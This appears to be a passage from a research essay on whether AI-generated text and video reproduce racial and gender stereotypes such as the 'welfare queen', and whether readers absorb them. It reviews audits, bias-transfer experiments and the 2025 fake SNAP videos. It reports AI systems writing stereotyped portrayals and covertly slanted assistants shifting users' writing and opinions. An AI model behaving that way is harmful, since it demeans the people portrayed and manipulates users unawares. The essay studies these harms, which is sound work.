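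But this is a single example, and the prompt demanded unequal penalties, so one of the girls had to behave worse. Castleman and Korolova counted the penalties but not the reasons given for them. If someone read the rest of the profiles and found that the model usually wrote about fights for Black girls and difficult divorces for white girls, that would be the best evidence so far that a language model writes controlling images.

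### What word counts miss

Most audits still rely on word counts, and a large recent one shows how little these may reveal about a story. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. It follows *Biased Tales*, a 2025 study by Rooein and colleagues that found cultural and gender differences in the heroes of generated children's stories. The new study's prompts differed only in whether they asked for a story for a daughter or for a son.

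Stories for sons had 8.5 percent more words about agency, such as acting and achieving, and 6.7 percent fewer about communion, meaning warmth and closeness to others. The direction was the same for all 35 countries mentioned in the prompts. But the difference was small, amounting to less than half a word about agency in a 150-word story.

Three reviewers then read 50 pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair emphasized these qualities more. For communion, their judgements agreed fairly well with the word counts, with a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was only 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for ability. Word counts can miss who is acting. For example, "The princess hoped that the brave knight would fight and win" is full of words about agency, but the princess does nothing. Muthukumarana and colleagues also used a GPT model as a judge,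 but its judgements didn't closely match the reviewers' either.

Researchers have also tested models with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or sentences used to score models. Many stereotype benchmarks consist of paired sentences that differ only in the group they mention. A model counts as biased if it assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks built from such pairs and found that it was often unclear what they were supposed to measure and that they contained many unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is.

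Suppose a benchmark pairs "The Black mother lied to the clerk" with "The white mother lied to the clerk". A model might assign the first a higher probability because it associates Black mothers with lying, or because "Black mother" appears more often than "white mother" in its training data, since writers seldom mention that a mother is white. The score would be the same either way. Scores may also poorly predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. Muthukumarana and colleagues cite research by Lum and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between standard bias tests and results on realistic tasks such as writing bedtime stories.

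Summaries offer a better comparison in one respect, because readers can check the original text to see what a model added or left out. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined how models summarise people's accounts of their own lives. Some summaries emphasised work more for Black women, and leisure more for white women, than the original accounts did. The added emphasis on Black women's work seemed to focus on its difficulty, without giving the women more credit for perseverance. This portrayal is closer to Nancy White's image of the mule than to GPT-4's resilient heroines.

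### Collins's images by name

Few audits look for Collins's images by name. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) comes close with a checklist that GPT-4o uses to decide whether an answer reflects any of ten stereotypes of Black people, including "welfare queen", "angry Black person" and "fatherless family". A model using this checklist might well flag a story about a mother who lies to the food-aid office. It might also flag a satire in which a politician invents a welfare queen to win votes, because the stereotype's name alone doesn't show whether a story uses the image or attacks it. The list has no entry for the mammy or the strong Black woman, so a story about a cleaner who happily works late without pay would probably pass.

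*Stereotypically Yours* (2026) studies AI companions with a racial identity, focusing on whether they seem aggressive or submissive. These traits distinguish the angry Black woman from the mammy better than a tone score can. The paper also observes that even unflattering stereotypes of white people, such as the arrogant white man, tend to imply a superior position. A count of negative words would treat "arrogant" and "submissive" much alike. But an employer could cite a woman's submissiveness to justify putting her in a badly paid job, while employers rarely keep men out of management for being arrogant.

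According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researcher Works to Analyze and Reduce Stereotypes of Black Girls*, Jennifer Turner's team identified the jezebel, one of Collins's controlling images, in ChatGPT's early images of young Black women and had to specify clothing to get rid of it. Castleman and Korolova found that two of four image models made Black girls look older than white girls of the same stated age, but the other two showed no consistent bias. Pictures can also affect text. *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals* (2024) found that stories about people in pictures were more alike when the people looked more typically Black.

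### What a better test would need

To test whether a current model writes the image of the welfare mother, researchers would first have to name the arrangement it might justify, such as low food aid payments, and write down what would make that arrangement look deserved. A story might qualify if it explains the mother's poverty only by her own choices. They would need to set these criteria before reading any stories, because Collins's images cover so many kinds of conduct that someone who looks for one afterwards can nearly always find it.

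The prompts should resemble ordinary requests. Some would leave the mother's race open, to see what race the model gives her. Others would state it, so that the researchers could compare stories from prompts that differ only in race. People would then read the stories with names and racial descriptions removed, and record why the mother is poor, who or what helps her, and whether the ending presents her situation as fair. They would distinguish a mother who lies because her payments don't cover the rent from one who lies to buy jewellery, whereas a word count would probably group them together.

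If the mother's character alone explained her poverty in 300 of 500 stories about Black mothers and in 100 of 500 about white mothers, that would be strong evidence that the model writes the image Collins described. If the figures were 300 and 290, the stories would attribute poverty to the mother's character about equally often for both groups. Such stories might still help to justify poverty, but they would not single out Black women. Stories about fathers would show whether gender matters too, and stories people wrote from the same prompts would show whether the model is any worse than human authors.

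Even then, we couldn't tell from the stories alone who gains from them. Collins had evidence from outside the image of the welfare mother, since politicians were defending budget cuts and employers wanted cheaper workers. Nobody has yet found similar evidence for GPT-4's image of the resilient woman at her mirror. It would have to show a clinic, an employer or a government citing Black women's strength as a reason to give them less.

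## Does generated text change what people believe and do?

A stereotype in generated text can help maintain a social hierarchy only if it affects the people who read it. The justification argument is missing this premise, and testing it requires studying readers and users instead of models. Bias transfer occurs when a stereotype passes from a model's output into what its users write, believe or decide. The evidence for it is strongest for what users write, and gets weaker as the effects come closer to those Collins described.

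### Writing with a biased assistant

In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) asked 414 people to write short stories. Some wrote unaided, and others could pick from up to three suggested words at a time, as on a phone keyboard. For each story, the suggestions came from a model that either followed stereotypes about gender and sexuality or went against them. In a story about a doctor, for example, one model would suggest "he" and the other "she".

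In some scenarios, suggestions that went against a stereotype led people to write significantly more stories that broke with it. But writers overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotyped ones, and stories that broke with the stereotype never outnumbered stories that followed it. For example, male presidents remained more common even when the keyboard kept suggesting a woman. The results for personality, such as whether a man or a woman was untrustworthy, were weaker and less consistent. Baumler and Daumé consider the overall effect an upper limit on what correcting a model could achieve, since no company is likely to sell a keyboard whose suggestions always go against stereotypes.

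Much of the stereotyping in these stories therefore came from the writers, but a chatbot leaves its user less to do. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) gave 123 university students a short biography of an undergraduate and asked them to write that person a career plan. Each biography came in two versions that differed only in name and pronouns. Forty students worked without AI, and the rest had to consult the model Llama 3.3 70B at least three times. For 42 of them, the model had hidden instructions to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones. For the other 41, it had instructions to go by the person's experience and skills and avoid gender stereotypes.

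A program then sorted each essay's sentences into agentic ones, about ambition or achievement, and communal ones, about warmth or cooperation. An essay's agency score is the share of its sentences that are agentic, so 12 out of 20 gives a score of 0.60. The gap is the average score for essays about men minus the average for essays about women. The researchers also had the model write essays by itself under both sets of instructions.

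| Who wrote the essays | Gap in agency score |
|---|---|
| Model alone, biased instructions | 0.343 |
| Students with the biased model | 0.242 |
| Students without AI | 0.117 |
| Students with the neutral model | 0.032 |
| Model alone, neutral instructions | 0.019 |

A gap of 0.242 means that a 20-sentence essay about a man has about five more agentic sentences than one about a woman with the same biography. The biased assistant made women sound less ambitious but hardly changed the essays about men. Students who used it also recommended a job dominated by the person's own sex 71 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other students. A job counted as dominated by one sex if that sex made up over 60 percent of its workers in US labour statistics.

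When students wrote with the biased model, the gap in their writing was about 70 percent of the gap in the model's own essays, a large share given that the students wrote the final text themselves. Some may have copied the model's sentences without agreeing with them. The researchers also instructed the model to be biased, so the experiment resembles a county office giving its caseworkers a chatbot with a slanted prompt. No student used the model without special instructions. In ordinary use the slant may be far smaller, as it was in the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues analysed. If the slant is tiny, people who pass on most of it will still write nearly even-handed text.

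Students working with the neutral model had a smaller gap than students working alone, which suggests that an assistant can also make people's writing less stereotyped. But each group had only about 20 essays about each sex, so this difference could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023), in which students reviewed one another's work in German with AI help. It found no bias in the students' writing, but the assistant's suggestions had no bias to transfer.

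### Opinions and first impressions

People can write something without believing it, so these essays are poor evidence of what the students thought. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested opinions directly in a paper published in March 2026. In two experiments, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. Some wrote alone, while others had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had slanted towards one side. Someone who typed "In my view" might see an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution.

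After writing, participants rated their position from 1 to 5. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who had seen the slanted suggestions were almost half a point closer to the tool's position than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people who had the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, explained in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that telling participants the AI was biased, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

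An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a similar result. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, the science writer Patricia Waldron (2023) reports that more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those who used a slanted AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with its slant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

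These results give some reason to think that someone who deletes the story about the lying mother may still be affected by it. But ignoring a suggestion is different from disbelieving it, and a person who didn't use the tool's sentence about the Constitution may still have found it a good argument. The suggestions were also explicit arguments about policy, whereas the food-aid story makes no argument. The closest equivalent would be a tool that completes a caseworker's sentence about single mothers with a remark that many of them hide a partner's income.

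*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested generated descriptions of people, which are more like fiction. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and picked character traits that seemed to fit them. They judged 24 faces without advice, then 24 new ones with advice supposedly from an AI. In two of the experiments, the advice was a description of about 30 words by GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to include particular traits.

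Other people had already rated how strongly they associated each trait with women or men. The researchers averaged these ratings for the traits a participant chose for men, did the same for women, and took the difference as that participant's bias. Participants leaned towards the stereotypes before they received any advice. Stereotyped descriptions increased this bias, and descriptions that gave men typically female traits and women typically male ones reversed it. In the third experiment, the gap between participants' choices for men and women was about half the gap in the stereotyped descriptions.

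The experiment made it rather easy for participants to follow the AI's advice. Each description stayed on the screen while they chose from nine traits, and GPT-3.5 had written it from three of them. Participants also thought the AI had inferred the person's character from the photograph. They may have been taking advice about a stranger without changing their minds about women. People defer to AI advice even when no social group is involved. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and changed their answer about a third of the time when an AI gave a different one.

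For a Black mother applying for food aid, however, the difference between deference and belief may not matter much. If a caseworker refuses her claim because a generated summary makes her sound evasive, she loses the aid even if the caseworker's general opinion of Black mothers has not changed.

Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment closer to this situation, in which people decided how much to bid on rental houses with help from a biased AI. When the AI explained its suggestions, people's decisions became more biased against Black hosts, but the effect disappeared once the suggestions stopped. The experiment is some of the best evidence that biased advice can cost Black people money, but it also suggests that brief exposure may not create lasting prejudice.

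### Felt harm and changed beliefs

Blodgett and Barocas, who co-wrote the 2020 survey, later helped test whether stereotyped errors change what people think. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), 600 participants saw a page of image-search results and imagined it came from their own phone's photo album. A typical page showed eight photographs for the search "oven", three of which contained no oven. The three mistakes were all pictures of women in one version and all pictures of men in another. A third version kept the pictures of women but changed the search to "bowl", which people don't associate with either sex.

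The researchers then measured participants' beliefs, such as who uses ovens more and how competent women are, and their attitudes, including agreement with flattering sexist statements. Participants also wrote tags and captions for other pictures, as paid workers do when preparing training data. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant effect of the stereotyped mistakes on any of these measures.

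The results were different when another 100 people rated how personally harmful they found such mistakes, from 0 to 9. Women rated the stereotyped ones 1.06 points worse than neutral ones, while the men's difference of 0.18 could easily have been due to chance. In a larger test, 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the mistakes made them feel. Women again rated the stereotyped mistakes worse, by 0.67 points, and this time men did too, by 0.33.

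These ratings support Chien and Danks's view that a portrayal can hurt people without changing anyone's conduct. They are limited evidence, though, because the researchers asked directly about harm, and rating a mistake on a screen differs greatly from feeling lasting shame. Some of the ratings also came from reactions that a company might not want to protect. Men found it worse for a system to wrongly detect lipstick on a man than on a woman, which Wang and colleagues think may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people.

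The lack of an effect on beliefs is only partly reassuring, because nearly everyone already knows the stereotype that links women with ovens, and three wrong photographs could add little to it. Wang and colleagues contrast their result with research that did find changed beliefs, using occupations that most people know nothing about, such as lapidary, a cutter of gemstones. They also suspect that the effects of familiar stereotypes build up too slowly for a single experiment to detect. If they are right, a story about a lying Black mother may have little effect on an American who has heard about welfare queens for forty years, but more on a child or a reader in a country where the image is unfamiliar.

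*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with generated pictures. Across three studies, 1,881 people used what looked like an image generator. The researchers controlled how many women and men appeared when someone asked for, say, a physicist, and used a timed sorting task to measure how readily people associated brilliance with men. Stereotyped pictures did not raise this association above its already fairly high level among people who had seen only objects, but pictures that went against the stereotype reduced it.

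The harm depends on what a stereotyped text or picture replaces. The pictures of stereotyped physicists did not measurably increase bias compared with pictures of objects, but they left people more biased than pictures that weakened the stereotype did. A model that usually portrays poor mothers as dishonest could help maintain inequality in the same way, if people read its text when they might have read about the factory instead. Few users would ask for text or pictures that go against the stereotype, however. In one of these studies, fewer than 5 percent of participants preferred such pictures, and most wanted pictures that matched society or showed a more even balance.

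*Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* found in five experiments with 2,994 American adults that people were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the available pictures were stereotyped. Making people aware of the stereotypes led them to avoid only those they considered harmful. A warning might therefore lead people to avoid the stereotype of the dishonest mother but not that of the cheerful cleaner who never asks for more pay, which most people would probably consider harmless.

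Generated pictures can also change decisions about people they don't depict. In the hiring experiment in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, 570 American adults judged applicants for a customer service job. Some applicants had AI-made faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Participants who had seen these faces put 72.5 percent of a set of real candidates forward for interview, compared with 77.4 percent among participants who had seen only real faces. That is about one in sixteen fewer interviews, though the candidates' written qualifications were the same for both groups. The experiment didn't test stereotypes, and the researchers deliberately chose unusually attractive faces.

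### The food-benefit videos

In autumn 2025, AI-generated versions of one of the controlling images Collins described reached a mass audience. When the Trump administration withheld payments from SNAP, the federal food-aid programme that serves about 42 million people, during a US government shutdown, fake videos of recipients began to spread online. KFF, a health policy organisation that monitors misinformation, found in *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* that most showed Black women. The videos showed the women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits without a job, and several had millions of views within days. AfroTech describes one, made with OpenAI's video tool Sora 2, in which a Black woman sells $2,500 a month in food stamps for cash.

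Fox News was among those fooled. On 31 October its website ran a story headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". According to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries' Complaints*, the story quoted one woman who called feeding her children "the taxpayer's responsibility" and another who said she had seven children by seven men. Fox then rewrote the story, gave it a headline that identified the videos as AI, and added an editor's note admitting the error. The quoted clips contained complaints and threats rather than boasts about fraud, but they similarly portray food aid as going to people who don't deserve it.

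Official figures describe a different group of people. USDA, the department that runs SNAP, reports that about 39 percent of recipients in fiscal year 2023 were children and 20 percent were elderly, so most were too young or too old to be expected to work. KFF reports that over half of SNAP households with children had earnings, and that more than 98 percent of recipients were eligible.

Some of the corrections were also wrong. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025) includes a fact-check stating that most SNAP recipients are white and not Hispanic. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, reports that in fiscal 2024 a little over 35 percent of recipients were white, nearly 25 percent were Black and nearly 17 percent were Hispanic, with the race of another 17 percent unknown. White people were the largest group, but they would be a majority only if nearly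 everyone whose race is unknown were white. The department has since updated its estimates for that year in Ward and Monkovic (2026), *Characteristics of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Households*, so the exact shares may differ slightly.

It is hard to say whether the videos turned anyone against food aid, or made people more willing to accept the pause in payments or stricter eligibility rules, because nobody compared viewers with similar people who hadn't seen them. Axios reports that some commenters celebrated the loss of benefits and seemed to turn against the whole programme, but people who already opposed SNAP were probably more likely to watch such a video to the end and comment on it. One user admitted that a video was fake and still encouraged others to share it, because it fitted what they already believed about fraud. The American Prospect (2025) says that the welfare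 queen stereotype "proved effective" in rationalising the pause. The videos can't have caused the pause, which came from the shutdown, or the stricter rules, which the magazine dates to July.

HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online — And Everyone Should Be Alarmed* reports a comment on a generated clip of a Black woman who claims to sell her benefits for profit. The commenter wrote, "That's why the government is taking [SNAP] away." Payments were in doubt because of a budget dispute in Washington, but the commenter blamed a dishonest woman, just as people who invoke the image of the welfare mother blame a lazy woman instead of a closed factory. One comment can't establish how many viewers reasoned this way, but it is a clear example of someone using a generated image to justify a loss of food aid.

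It is much less clear that the stereotype came from the AI. The coverage by Axios, KFF and TheWrap doesn't include the instructions people gave the video tools. Someone may have asked for a Black woman bragging about selling her food stamps, in which case the stereotype came from the user and the tool added a convincing face and voice. Or someone may have asked only for a mother upset about losing her benefits, and the tool may have made her Black and given her seven children. Only the second case would support the premise that AI systems reproduce controlling images by default. Researchers could check by giving the same tools a vague request several hundred times and recording who appears.

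Many of the makers probably wanted money, since social media platforms pay for attention. Rianna Walcott of the Black Communication and Technology Lab told Axios that this was "outrage farming", which doesn't require accurate or interesting content. Collins looked among politicians, taxpayers and employers for those who benefited from the image of the welfare mother. Here the beneficiaries include video makers who may have no opinion about food aid but earn more when a video makes people angry. Video tools also make the image much cheaper to produce. In the 1980s a politician needed an audience and at least an anecdote to spread it, but now anyone can make a video of a witness who never existed.

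OpenAI told Axios that Sora's videos carry visible, moving watermarks and that it acts on reports of misuse. Google, whose Veo 3 makes similar videos, pointed to its ban on hateful content. A watermark might have prevented Fox's mistake, but it would not have stopped the user who knew the video was fake and shared it anyway. Warnings also failed in the autocomplete experiments, which is another reason not to rely on labels.

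### Measuring support for a benefit cut

None of these experiments measured whether generated stereotypes make people more willing to accept inequality, for example by supporting a cut in food aid. The closest measure is probably Wang and colleagues' set of flattering sexist statements, and scores on it didn't change. Hossain and colleagues cite research by Fisher and colleagues (2025) in which politically biased chatbots changed how people allocated resources, but those chatbots promoted a political position rather than a stereotype. Gilliam asked viewers of a newscast about Rhonda Germaine the right questions about welfare, but the newscast was made by people and shown once.

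An experiment could start with stories that a current chatbot writes when asked for stories about a mother applying for food aid. The researchers would pick stories that attribute her poverty only to her character, then write a second version of each that attributes it to a factory closure and changes as little else as possible. They would produce each version with a Black mother and with a white mother, and assign each of the four combinations to a different group of readers. A fifth group would read about something unrelated, such as a lost dog. Participants would read one story a week for three months, since reading a single story is a poor model of using a chatbot every day.

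The questions about food aid should appear in what looks like a separate survey, so that participants don't guess the purpose. The survey could ask how much a family of three should receive each month, whether the county should cut its payments, and how fair society is. Participants could also divide a five-dollar bonus between themselves and a food bank, because people can express an opinion without giving anything up. The survey should separately ask what share of applicants lie, because a stereotype may change that belief without making someone accept inequality. For example, someone may come to believe that many applicants lie and still oppose a cut because the children need to eat.

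Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual standard of significance, researchers need about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the size of the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the stories move opinion by a tenth of a standard deviation, n is 1,568. Testing whether the mother's race changes the effect of the stereotype means comparing one difference with another, which doubles n to 3,136 per group, or 15,680 people in five groups. The study would have to recruit more than that, because some participants would drop out. Most of the experiments on bias transfer had a few hundred participants and could easily have missed an effect this small.

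Suppose that three months after the last story, 30 percent of readers of the dog story favoured a cut. If the figure were 36 percent for readers of the dishonest Black mother and 31 percent for readers of the dishonest white mother, the stereotype would be working as Collins described. If it were 36 percent for both, the stories would be turning readers against everyone who needs food aid, whatever their race. If all three figures were 30 percent, defenders of the justification argument would have to explain why three months of such stories had no effect. They might say that readers already knew the stereotype too well for the stories to change their views, and they could test that by repeating the experiment with teenagers or in another country.

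Choosing the worst stories shows what a stereotype can do, but not how a chatbot affects its ordinary users. Measuring that would require another experiment that compares a random sample of the model's stories with a sample that people wrote from the same request. If both had the same effect on readers, the model would be spreading the stereotype without making it worse. Stories about a poor but cheerful woman would also be worth including, to test whether Kay and Jost's result holds for generated text.

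Showing thousands of people demeaning stories and waiting three months to tell them why would be ethically problematic. Some participants would be Black mothers who receive food aid. Allan and colleagues make the related point that researchers can't ethically release biased systems where real decisions depend on them. A company that runs a chatbot could avoid much of this problem. Once it has a version that no longer portrays poor mothers as dishonest by default, it could give that version to a random half of its users first and, with their consent, survey both halves about food aid a few months later. Nobody would see more stereotypes than they would have seen anyway, and the stories would be ones people had asked for.
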